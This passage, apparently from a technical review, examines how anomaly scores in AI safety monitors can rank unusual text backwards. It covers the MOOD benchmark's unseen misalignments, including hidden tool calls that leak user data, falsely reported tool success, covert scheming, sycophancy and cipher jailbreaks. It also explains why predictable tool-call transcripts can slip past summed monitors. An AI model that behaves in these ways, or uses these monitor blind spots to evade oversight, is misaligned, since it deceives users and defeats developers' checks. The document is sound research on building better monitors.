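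| Enron emails → spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages → spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row makes likelihood look worse than perplexity would. Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole text, and they attribute its failure to the length of the newsgroup posts. Length also distorted the total in the film-review comparison above, and averaging over tokens corrected this.

Differences in length may also make the ratio look better than it is, because its logarithm is a sum over tokens too. If fine-tuning lowers surprisal by 0.3 nats per token on newsgroup posts, a post of 300 tokens scores −90, but an equally typical post of 20 tokens scores only −6 and looks stranger. This could explain some of the perfect separation in the first row. The results for commands and queries are better evidence for the ratio, because their ordinary and strange texts came from the same dataset and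 probably differed less in length.

The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that these messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which the pretrained model also assigns low probability. The low probabilities then cancel in the ratio, as they did for static in the image experiments.

The ratio can also rank texts in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate school mathematics problems from general questions, computing it on the question alone with Llama 2 and MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. AUROC was 0.112 for one set of general questions and 0.054 for another, but 0.976 for a third set, about everyday physical tasks. They attribute the low values to the shortness of the questions. In their examples, MetaMath assigned every question a lower probability than Llama 2 did,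 and the long mathematics problem had by far the highest ratio, which suggests that summing over tokens was again part of the problem.

Letting MetaMath answer the question first improved detection. MetaMath tends to turn general questions into calculations or repeat itself. The ratio for the answer given the question had AUROCs of 0.688 and 0.716 on the two difficult sets, which is better than chance but too weak for a monitor that must keep false alarms to 1%.

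### A few odd tokens in a long text

An average can also hide a strange passage among predictable ones. Suppose 980 tokens of a 1,000-token automated transcript belong to a template and have a surprisal of 0.3 nats each, while the other 20 describe something highly unusual and have a surprisal of 6 nats each. The average is (980 × 0.3 + 20 × 6)/1,000 ≈ 0.41 nats, far below the 2 nats of ordinary chat. A single threshold for mixed traffic would miss this transcript, though it might still stand out among transcripts of the same kind, which average about 0.3 nats.

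One remedy is to average over short windows and keep the highest result. A 50-token window that contains all 20 of the odd tokens averages 2.58 nats, which is above the average for chat. Windows would also help with the repeated phrase, because the window containing the first copy averages 2.6 nats however many copies follow. They don't help when odd tokens are spread evenly through the transcript, since each window then also averages 0.41 nats. Windows also give every text more chances to cause a false alarm. With 20 separate windows and a 1% false alarm rate for each, a monitor would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts if the windows were independent. Keeping the total at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per window.

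A related remedy, counting only the tokens that matter, has better evidence. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied a detector for employees who misuse their access to company systems. It used simulated activity logs with scripted incidents, covering 42,468 working days of 149 employees. Each day became a short text containing a profile of the employee, then a record of what they did. Angdembay fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the days of employees with no recorded misuse and scored each new day by its average surprise per token.

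| Tokens counted in the average | AUROC, all employees | AUROC, each insider's own days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Activity only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The score for all tokens is the average of the other two scores, weighted by number of tokens. The profile tokens carried almost no information about incidents, and including them lowered AUROC from 0.843 to 0.663. The model's predictions were the same in all three rows, so the whole difference comes from which tokens the score includes.

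The right-hand column compares an insider's incident days only with the same person's normal days. In the middle column, 99.53% of the pairs are from different employees, so a detector could do well by ranking people without identifying the days on which the incidents happened.

Leaving the profile out of the average doesn't remove its influence, because the model still reads it before predicting the activity. When Angdembay replaced an employee's profile with someone else's, the surprise of the same activity rose by 0.15 nats per token. The model before fine-tuning showed no such change. On its own, a high score can therefore mean that the day was unusual for that employee, that the employee differs from the people in the training data, or that the record contains fields that are hard to predict.

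## Do distances between activations rank unusual text correctly?

Perplexity depends only on how predictable the tokens are. To make its predictions, a language model also computes activations that carry information about subject, tone and task, and a monitor can compare these with the activations that ordinary text produces. The basic version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a collection of ordinary texts and record its activations at one layer, for example averaged over the tokens of each text.
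2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together.
3. Score a new text with activations z by its Mahalanobis distance, √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].
4. Flag the text if its distance is above a threshold set on other ordinary texts.

The second step needs a lot of data. If each text is represented by 1,000 activations, Σ has about 500,000 separate entries. A few hundred texts won't vary at all in most directions, so a Σ estimated from them has no inverse. Saghir avoids this by reducing each text to nine numbers that summarise how its representation changes from layer to layer, such as how sharply it turns between neighbouring layers. Saghir also adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to keep the inverse stable. The reference for each task was about 200 to 250 ordinary texts, and the main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which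 has 600 million parameters.

### The same features, ranked backwards

This setup produced the first section's AUROCs for hateful tweets, 0.444 for the distance score and 0.644 for a labelled classifier, on held-out tweets matched for length. The classifier learned from labelled tweets and chatbot messages which combinations of features indicate toxicity. The distance score was based only on ordinary texts, and using it to detect toxicity assumes that toxic texts lie farther away.

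Ironic tweets gave a similar result. With non-ironic tweets as the reference, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.435 (95% interval 0.396 to 0.474), while a classifier trained on labelled tweets reached 0.614. Saghir had fixed the features and the direction of the score before extracting any features from the test tweets. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the average distance to the ten nearest reference texts didn't help (AUROC 0.415).

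The toxic and ironic texts scored low because they were more tightly clustered than ordinary texts, even though their average position was farther from the reference.

### Centre and spread

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Let μ be the reference mean and ν the mean of the group being scored. For any member z of the group,

(z − μ)² = (z − ν)² + 2(z − ν)(ν − μ) + (ν − μ)².

Averaged over the group, the middle term is zero, because z − ν averages zero. The average squared distance is therefore the group's variance plus the squared distance between the two means. With many features the same steps give

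average squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC),

where P is the inverse of the reference covariance and C is the covariance of the group. The first term depends only on where the group's centre lies. The second, the trace of PC, adds up the group's variance in every direction, in units of the reference variance.

Suppose ordinary texts have nine independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their squared distance from the mean averages 9. Suppose also that a group of strange texts is centred 1 unit from that mean, and its features have a standard deviation of 0.8. Its squared distance from the ordinary mean averages 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. If both groups are normally distributed, the AUROC is about one third, and a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary texts would flag fewer than one in a thousand of the strange ones.

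The table gives Saghir's measurements on length-matched test data. The middle columns show how much each term differs between the strange and ordinary groups.

| Strange texts | AUROC | Difference in centre term | Difference in spread term | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.545 |
| Toxic chatbot messages | 0.457 | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.572 |
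| Toxic online comments | 0.467 | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.488 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | +0.27 | −1.75 | not tested |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.657 | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.685 |
| Spam messages | 0.742 | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.636 |

In the first four rows, the smaller spread lowers the distance more than the farther centre raises it. Jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, are also more tightly clustered than ordinary prompts, but their centre is so far away that the distance still ranks them as more unusual.

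For the last column, Saghir moved every strange point directly away from or towards its group's centre until both groups had the same spread. This stretched the hateful tweets by about 12%. AUROC rose by 0.101 for the tweets and 0.115 for the chatbot messages, both statistically clear increases. AUROC fell by 0.106 for spam, whose wide spread had been helping the detector.

The identity concerns average squared distances, so it doesn't determine AUROC. After the adjustment, toxic comments had a larger average squared distance than polite ones, yet AUROC stayed slightly below 0.5. AUROC is the share of toxic-polite pairs in which the toxic comment is farther away, and a few very distant toxic comments can raise the average without changing the order of many pairs. The adjustment also can't be used as a fix, since it requires labels and may move points to places that no real text occupies.

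A monitor could flag unusually short distances as well as unusually long ones, as the typicality test does with likelihood. In Saghir's version, AUROC rose from 0.406 to 0.494 for hateful tweets and from 0.468 to 0.502 for toxic comments, so the scores went from ranking these texts in reverse to ranking them about as well as chance. But it fell from 0.831 to 0.691 for spam and from 0.748 to 0.666 for jailbreak prompts.

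### When smaller activations look ordinary

The identity also answers a question left open by the work on feature norms: when does a text that produces small activations get a low distance? Suppose its activations are ordinary ones multiplied by a factor c below 1. The centre of such texts is cμ, and their spread is c² times the ordinary spread. With 1,000 directions, the average squared distance is

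(1 − c)²M² + 1,000c²,

where M is the Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean to the point at which all activations are zero.

| Factor c | M² = 250 | M² = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 650 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 213 | 2,050 |
| 0 | 250 | 4,000 |

Mild shrinkage lowers the score in both columns. Severe shrinkage raises it only if the reference mean is far enough from zero, so a developer can check M² on the reference data before deployment. Real activations won't all shrink by the same factor, but the calculation shows that the same change can lower a text's score on one monitor and raise it on another.

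### Length and other controls

Spam messages in Saghir's development data were on average 2.3 times as long as normal ones. To control for this, Saghir binned the texts by token count, drew equal numbers of ordinary and strange texts from each bin, and computed AUROC on the combined sample, averaging over five random draws. The first section cited a different score from the nine-feature distance, one that measures how widely a text's token representations scatter and how far they move between layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreak prompts.

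Matching can also reveal a signal. On spam, it raised a third score, based on how much the distance fluctuates from layer to layer, from 0.528 to 0.805. For the nine-feature distance, the reversals remained after matching, but matching kept only 30% of the spam data, so the matched spam results cover a narrow range of lengths.

The reversals also didn't depend much on the model or the choice of features. Across five models from 360 million to 4 billion parameters and four tasks, AUROC stayed on the same side of chance in 19 of 20 cases and was exactly 0.500 in the other. Saghir had picked the nine features from 21 candidates using labels from the same four tasks, and so repeated the selection with each task left out in turn. AUROC was still below 0.5 for toxic chatbot messages and hateful tweets.

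The distance and perplexity fail on different texts. On one length-matched sample, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.298 for spam, compared with 0.867 for the distance. Perplexity did better on toxic chatbot messages, with 0.591 compared with 0.410 for the distance.

Saghir looked at ten further datasets and found no significant reversal. The distance was above chance on five and inconclusive on the other five. It did best where the subject changed, as with encyclopaedia entries (AUROC 0.792) and news articles (0.687). The reversals on other datasets were mild. A detector with an AUROC of 0.444 is close to useless rather than reliably wrong, and for the toxic chatbot messages the interval on held-out data included 0.5.

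This study classifies text as "OOD" by a label, such as toxic or ironic, rather than by how strange it is. A rude comment may be no more unusual than a polite one. A low anomaly score would then arguably be correct, but a monitor that relies on it to find rude comments would still fail. None of the models was as large as those companies deploy.

### Near-perfect detection, but of what?

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, report much better results from a detector that also learns only from safe text. It uses three separate embedding models, rather than the monitored model's activations, to turn each text into vectors meant to represent its meaning, and scales every vector to the same length. For each embedding, it computes four statistics about nearest neighbours, such as whether the text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe text. A density model fitted to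 these twelve numbers on safe prompts produces the anomaly score.

With general-purpose safe prompts as the reference, AUROC was at least 0.995 for harmful requests about code and about human resources. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, one version of the detector had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982.

These figures compare harmful prompts from a specialised benchmark with safe prompts from general instruction datasets. A detector that flagged every request about code would do just as well on the code test, because the test contains few harmless ones. The language results have the same weakness. A test of transfer between languages needs safe text in each language, as the false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations in the first section show. Saghir's comparisons are much harder because they match the two groups for length and, in most cases, draw them from the same source.

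The new detector did worse when the two groups were more alike. On OR-Bench, where the safe prompts are deliberately close to harmful ones, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934. With the first version, a threshold that passed 95% of the safe prompts also passed 22% of the toxic ones. (The paper calls this a false alarm rate, but 22.17% is 133 of the 600 toxic prompts and isn't a whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.) Every method had an AUROC of about 0.5 when the reference texts were answers people had preferred in a set of conversations and the strange texts were answers they had rejected. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the preferred answers also contain a lot of toxic text.

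Two of the four statistics are based on the safe texts that fall within a neighbourhood of the new text, and the other texts in the test determine that neighbourhood's size. If a test set contains many similar harmful prompts, each has others close to it, so its neighbourhood is small and contains no safe texts. Tight clustering, which lowered the Mahalanobis distance, therefore makes this detector more sensitive. But a single harmful request in live traffic does not come with similar prompts. Without these two statistics, the error rate at the same kind of threshold rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%, so much of the reported performance may depend on testing similar prompts together.

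Ganguly and colleagues also reported stronger reversals than Saghir's. One of their baselines, a plain Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of six collections of harmful or adversarial prompts, with a low of 0.224. On six collections of toxic text, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73. Collections of attack prompts often share a format, so tight clustering might explain the low values, but they didn't measure spread or match for length.

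### A familiar question, an unusual way of answering

Activations might also reveal an anomaly that the text hardly shows. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internals to detect when it produces an answer by an unusual process. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, and by a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted a mean and covariance to activations from easy questions with names from the first set. They then tested the detector on hard questions with names from both sets, using names that were not in the fitting data.

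The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.419 |

Llama never properly learned to follow the faulty rule on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so some of its results were poor because there was little to detect. On city populations it did learn the rule, and the distance still performed at chance. The science task was also flawed because nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even normal test questions looked unlike the reference.

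EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, found that the squared distance between the centres of the normal and anomalous groups, divided by the total variance of the activations, predicted the method's performance well, with three exceptions. The groups were less separated in Llama than in Mistral. This fits the identity, since a small shift in the centre adds little to a distance dominated by spread. More elaborate processing of the activations gave nearly the same results as the plain distance, and EleutherAI set aside further work on the method.

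Detection did improve when the detector had unlabelled test examples as well as trusted ones. In an earlier report on Mistral, EleutherAI found that adding them raised the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.94. This helps an investigator who can collect suspicious behaviour and study it later, but not a monitor that has to catch the first case.

### Harder inputs, sparser activations

The quirky-model tests moved from easy questions to hard ones, and difficulty alone changes a model's activations. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated the final layer's activations are at the last token of a prompt. Its main measure is the share of the total squared activation that comes from the largest 5% or 10% of values. A higher share means a sparser representation.

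Unlike most of the evidence on text, these experiments vary the inputs in steps. Sparsity rose across five difficulty levels of mathematics problems, as the researchers increased the number of answer options from 10 to 15 to 20, and as prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. It was also higher when a prompt contradicted what the model had learned. The trend is clear in averages over a dataset but noisy for individual inputs, which a monitor has to assess. It is also weak or absent before the last few layers.

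Jin and colleagues attribute the effect to training. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts linked by logical rules. In the largest model, activations first became more concentrated, then spread out again as the model mastered the material. This suggests that activations for unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because they have not finished spreading out. But the differences between memorised and new facts were small. After 2,500 training steps, the largest 5% of values made up 29.6% of the squared activation for memorised facts and 30.1% for the hardest new ones.

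A sparser representation can be nearer to the reference or farther from it. The Mahalanobis distance depends on both the size and the direction of the activations, while the sparsity measure ignores their overall size. Suppose the reference mean is zero and the activations become concentrated in a few values, with the total squared activation unchanged. If the original values had a standard deviation of 1 in the reference data, the squared distance falls to a quarter when the few values have a standard deviation of 2 and quadruples when they have one of 0.5. Jin and colleagues don't report which of these happens, so we can't predict from their result whether a distance monitor would rank harder inputs correctly.

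Sparsity could itself serve as an anomaly score, but a monitor that flagged sparse activations would tend to flag difficult inputs, such as long contracts or competition problems, even when they are ordinary traffic. Adding answer options makes a prompt longer as well as harder, so anyone testing such a score would first need to match prompts for length.

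## What happens when a safety monitor relies on such a score?

A developer can use an anomaly score alongside a guard model. A guard model learns from labelled examples, so it can miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to label. An anomaly score might catch that harm because it is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test this idea on conversations with AI assistants.

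### Seven kinds of unseen misalignment

Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they haven't seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model's ratings to sort the results into safe and unsafe. Then they tested the guard models on seven kinds of misalignment that the training set leaves out:

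- Jailbreaks: a user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers.
- Missing tools: a function for creating playlists returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool calls: a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant e-mails the user's profile and chat log to someone before answering, without mentioning it.
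- Insecure code: the assistant writes a web application that lets outsiders tamper with its database.
- Scheming: the assistant's private reasoning plans to harm the user without arousing suspicion, while its reply sounds caring.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant lavishes praise on the user, even for a bad idea.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful or compromising behaviour.

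To check that these failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search for each one in a sample of the guard model's training conversations. It flagged 0.3% to 2.9% of the conversations as matches for six of the seven kinds of failure, and 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judging model. The base models' pretraining data may well have included descriptions of such behaviour, so the failures may be new only to the safety training.

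### What the anomaly scores added

The perplexity score came from a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations, averaged over all the tokens of a conversation. The Mahalanobis distance used the guard model's own activations at the last token. Feng and colleagues combined the scores by addition:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set every threshold to flag 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations. The table gives recall when the base model is Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

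| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
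| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both scores raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% with the familiar kinds included, and from 31.3% to 39.2% over the seven unseen kinds alone.

The size of the gain varied with the base model. With Qwen2.5 32B the average rose from 36.0% to 43.5%, but with Gemma 2 27B it rose only from 40.4% to 40.8%, possibly because the researchers hadn't tuned the training settings for that size. The gain also varied with the threshold. In an appendix, the best combination gained 2.3 points over the guard model at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 12.2 points at 2%. The appendix's figures at 1% differ slightly from those above.

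Some of the gain from the Mahalanobis distance may have come from measuring harm a second time rather than from measuring unfamiliarity. The guard model had learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations, and the distance measures how far a conversation is from the safe ones. When Feng and colleagues computed the distance on the activations of the original pretrained model instead of the guard model, average recall was between 39.3% and 40.0%, barely above the guard model alone.

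In a plot of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The tool deceptions and insecure code lay farthest from that line. Using the distance improved recall on them the most in relative terms, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.0% to 0.4% on hidden tool calls. Recall on scheming rose more in absolute terms, from 24.8% to 43.4%.

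### Worse than flagging at random

The threshold flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so a score unrelated to the failure would also flag about 1% of the misaligned ones, or about 15 of the 1,488 transcripts with hidden tool calls. The guard model alone flagged about 42, and adding perplexity reduced that to one or two.

Adding the perplexity term raises both the threshold and every conversation's score. A transcript can lose its flag if the term adds less to its score than to the threshold. This happened to about 40 transcripts, most likely because their perplexity was lower than that of ordinary conversations. Tool calls and their replies follow fixed formats, which makes them easy to predict. Across six other base models, adding perplexity also never raised recall on either kind of tool deception.

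The evidence is weaker for the other two low figures, because the guard model alone flagged only 0.6% of the missing-tool transcripts and none of the insecure code. Most of these misses came from the guard model, and adding perplexity didn't correct them.

Even for hidden tool calls, this is an inference, because Feng and colleagues don't report the perplexity of each group separately. Very low recall doesn't establish an AUROC below 0.5, since recall depends only on the top of each distribution and AUROC depends on all of it. Suppose ordinary scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the 1% threshold is 2.33. A normally distributed group with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.57, slightly better than chance, yet only about 1 in 100,000 of its members would exceed the threshold.

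Feng and colleagues attribute the poor results to dilution. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, the only tool it has. Only a few tokens are surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Sycophantic answers contain flattery throughout, so perplexity detects them much better.

Dilution explains why perplexity doesn't help with tool deception, but not fully why it did harm. If the rest of the transcript were as predictable as ordinary chat, dilution would make the transcript look average. It can score below average only if the surrounding text is easier to predict than ordinary chat. Both explanations can be true, and someone with the data could test them by comparing perplexity on the tool-call text with perplexity on everything else.

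### How a low anomaly score cancels an alarm

Suppose the guard model's threshold is 4 and a transcript scores 4.5, so the guard model correctly flags it. The developer then adds a weighted anomaly score to the guard model's score. To keep false alarms at 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold for the total, say to 6. The transcript consists mostly of predictable tool calls, so its weighted anomaly score is only 0.5. Its total is 5, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

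| | Guard score | Weighted anomaly score | Total | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 4.5 | – | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Sum of both | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | No |

When the two scores are added, a transcript with a guard score of 4.5 stays flagged only if its anomaly score is at least 1.5. Looking ordinary therefore counts as evidence of safety, even when the guard model has already found something wrong.

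Feng and colleagues introduce their proposal as a monitor that checks whether a conversation is safe and whether it is familiar, and flags any conversation that fails either check. The formula they tested instead adds the two scores.

One anomaly score can also offset another when a monitor combines them. With the Mahalanobis distance alone, the monitor caught 8.5% of hidden tool calls. Adding perplexity lowered this to 2.2%. The same change lowered recall on missing tools from 2.7% to 0.7% and on insecure code from 1.8% to 0.6%. The weights were reset for each combination, so some of the drop may come from giving the distance less weight. The method for choosing λ doesn't prevent such drops, because it checks only that recall on familiar harms doesn't fall.

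### Separate thresholds joined by "or"

A monitor that checked the two scores separately would give each its own threshold and flag a conversation if either score exceeded its threshold. It would still flag the transcript above as long as the guard threshold stayed at 4, because a low anomaly score couldn't cancel a flag from the guard score.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rules on a simple model. On ordinary inputs, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a group of strange inputs raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution as before, so the summed test flags these inputs no more often than ordinary ones. Separate tests still respond to the score that rose.

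The table extends their model to larger shifts. Every monitor has a 1% false positive rate, split equally between the two scores when they have separate thresholds.

| Shift in guard score | Shift in anomaly score | Recall, guard alone | Recall, sum | Recall, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | 75% | 97% | 89% |
| +3 | 0 | 75% | 42% | 67% |
| +3 | −3 | 75% | 1% | 66% |
| 0 | +3 | 1% | 42% | 67% |

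The sum is best when both scores rise, because it can combine two moderate pieces of evidence, as Magesh and colleagues also point out. When the anomaly score falls, the sum misses nearly everything the guard model would have caught, while the separate thresholds lose 9 points.

The monitor loses those 9 points by staying within the limit on false alarms. If both scores keep their original 1% thresholds, the monitor can flag up to 2% of ordinary conversations, or about 43 of MOOD's 2,160 instead of 22. To avoid this, a developer has to raise the guard model's threshold. In MOOD, cutting the guard model's false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% lowered its average recall from 38.8% to 33.7%, and the anomaly score would have to make up those 5 points before the monitor improved. A developer could also split the limit unevenly, for instance by giving the guard model 0.8% and the anomaly score 0.2%.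 Feng and colleagues don't report results for separate thresholds, so their paper doesn't show whether this rule would beat 45.7%.

Neither rule can treat a low anomaly score as suspicious. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) considers only combinations in which raising one score, with the others held fixed, never makes an input look more ordinary. The paper calls this constraint natural, which is true if every score rises as inputs become stranger. If a score falls instead, the constraint rules out the two-sided test, which flags both high and low scores and would catch the strangest inputs.

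### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The Mahalanobis distance also produced the opposite error. With it, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues translated into Swahili, compared with 10.9% with perplexity, although both versions flagged only 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

This can push the false alarm rate well above its limit. If 2% of a service's safe traffic were in Swahili, the monitor using the Mahalanobis distance would flag nearly 3% of all safe traffic instead of 1%, and about two thirds of those false alarms would come from Swahili speakers.

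Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that rate to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the distance divides by the variance of the reference data in each direction. Suppose the reference data holds 40,000 conversations, and Swahili lies 100 standard deviations from their mean in a direction in which they hardly vary. Adding the 20 Swahili conversations multiplies the variance in that direction by about 6, which shortens the distance from 100 to about 41.

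Even after the repair, the rate of 7.6% is still far above 1%, and a developer has to notice each new kind of harmless input before adding examples of it. The repair also shortens the distance for anything else in the same direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. MOOD contains none of those, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them.

Adding a different score caused far fewer false alarms. Feng and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned model to rate how certain it was that a conversation was aligned, then added its uncertainty to the guard score. This monitor flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, but its average recall was 41.2%, lower than with the Mahalanobis distance. It caught 77.9% of the controlling conversations, fewer than the 82.7% that the guard model caught alone.

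### When a score decides what gets reviewed

Running their best monitor on every conversation would take too much computation, so large services screen in stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most negative examples and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind's lightweight probe sends about 8% of traffic to a language model for a second check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

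*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a month of live-traffic testing of the Anthropic system described in the first section. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Many more false alarms are acceptable at a first stage than at a final one, because a first-stage false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't block a user.

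Loosening the threshold helps with borderline inputs but not with strange inputs whose scores fall. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a vector 0.9 times the ordinary length scored so far below average that a screen would miss it even if it escalated the highest-scoring half of all traffic.

The stronger stages can't recover these misses. If the screen escalates 2% of some kind of misconduct, overall recall for that kind is at most 2%, even with a perfect reviewer.

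Review records can hide the problem too. Suppose a service has 1,000 harmful conversations, of which 900 are mildly strange and 100 are extremely strange. The screen escalates 800 of the first group and none of the second, and the reviewer confirms 760. According to the log, the reviewer catches 95% of the harm it receives, but the system as a whole catches only 76%. If the developer retrains the screen on the logged cases, the training data will include none of the 100 extremely strange conversations. Randomly checking unflagged traffic is one way to find them.

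Some pipelines escalate only uncertain cases. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a lightweight classifier escalates prompts whose scores fall in a middle band and blocks or allows the rest. Narrowing the band saved computation but let through more harmful prompts. An anomaly score used this way would do worst on inputs far stranger than those that score highest, because their low scores would place them among the prompts allowed outright.

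Anthropic's system also adds scores together. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a middling probe score can pull down the total even when the classifier's score is high. This seems to work well here. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone, and about 198,000 attempts to break the full system turned up one high-risk vulnerability. But both scores should normally rise with harm because the probe and classifier were trained on labelled harmful exchanges, and an anomaly score has no such training.

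An anomaly score can be useful in a staged system if it only adds cases to the review queue. Suppose a guard model escalates 5% of a million daily conversations, and the developer also escalates the 0.5% with the highest anomaly scores. Reviewers then receive at most 5,000 extra cases a day. The guard model can still escalate a strange conversation with a low anomaly score, so adding the score doesn't make that conversation less likely to be reviewed.

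### The case for keeping anomaly scores

One argument for anomaly scores is that labelled data can't cover every failure. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only once people use a model in the full variety of real situations, however carefully its developer tested it. A guard model can't train on examples of failures that nobody has seen. Ganguly and colleagues add that attackers have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a detector trained only on safe text should flag their attacks.

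MOOD supports that last claim for jailbreaks, where the two anomaly scores raised recall by almost 24 points, more than for any other kind. The claim doesn't apply to hidden tool calls, in which the user asks an innocent question and the assistant misbehaves in a standard format.

Adding anomaly scores can also take less compute than using a bigger guard model. With Qwen2.5, a guard model of 1.5 billion parameters plus both scores had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger. Feng and colleagues emphasize this result, but it didn't hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard model with both scores reached 34.8% and the largest alone reached 40.4%.

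More varied training data is the main alternative. To test it, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. Recall on scheming reached 81.6%, compared with 51.4% for the original guard model with both anomaly scores. They also trained six guard models, each on one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model did much better than the six together on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but not on the other failures, and they conclude that variety doesn't reliably help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, though, because each of the six could flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%.

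Labelled examples of a related failure improved detection far more than an anomaly score did. Training on examples of hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, while the Mahalanobis distance raised it to only 2.7%. Labelled examples helped much less with insecure code, which has no close relative among the other six failures. Training on all six gave a recall of 1.9%, about the same as the 1.8% from the Mahalanobis distance, which used none of those examples.

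## How can a falling score be found before and after deployment?

A developer who wants to keep an anomaly score needs to know where it falls. Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to this, because they compare ordinary inputs with a few collections of strange ones that nobody has put in order. A test for a falling score needs an ordered series, and the developer can build one as follows:

1. Choose an axis of strangeness that anyone can measure without using the score, such as the number of times a phrase repeats.
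2. Take ordinary inputs and make several versions of each, one for every step along the axis, while changing as little else as possible. For text, this includes keeping the length the same.
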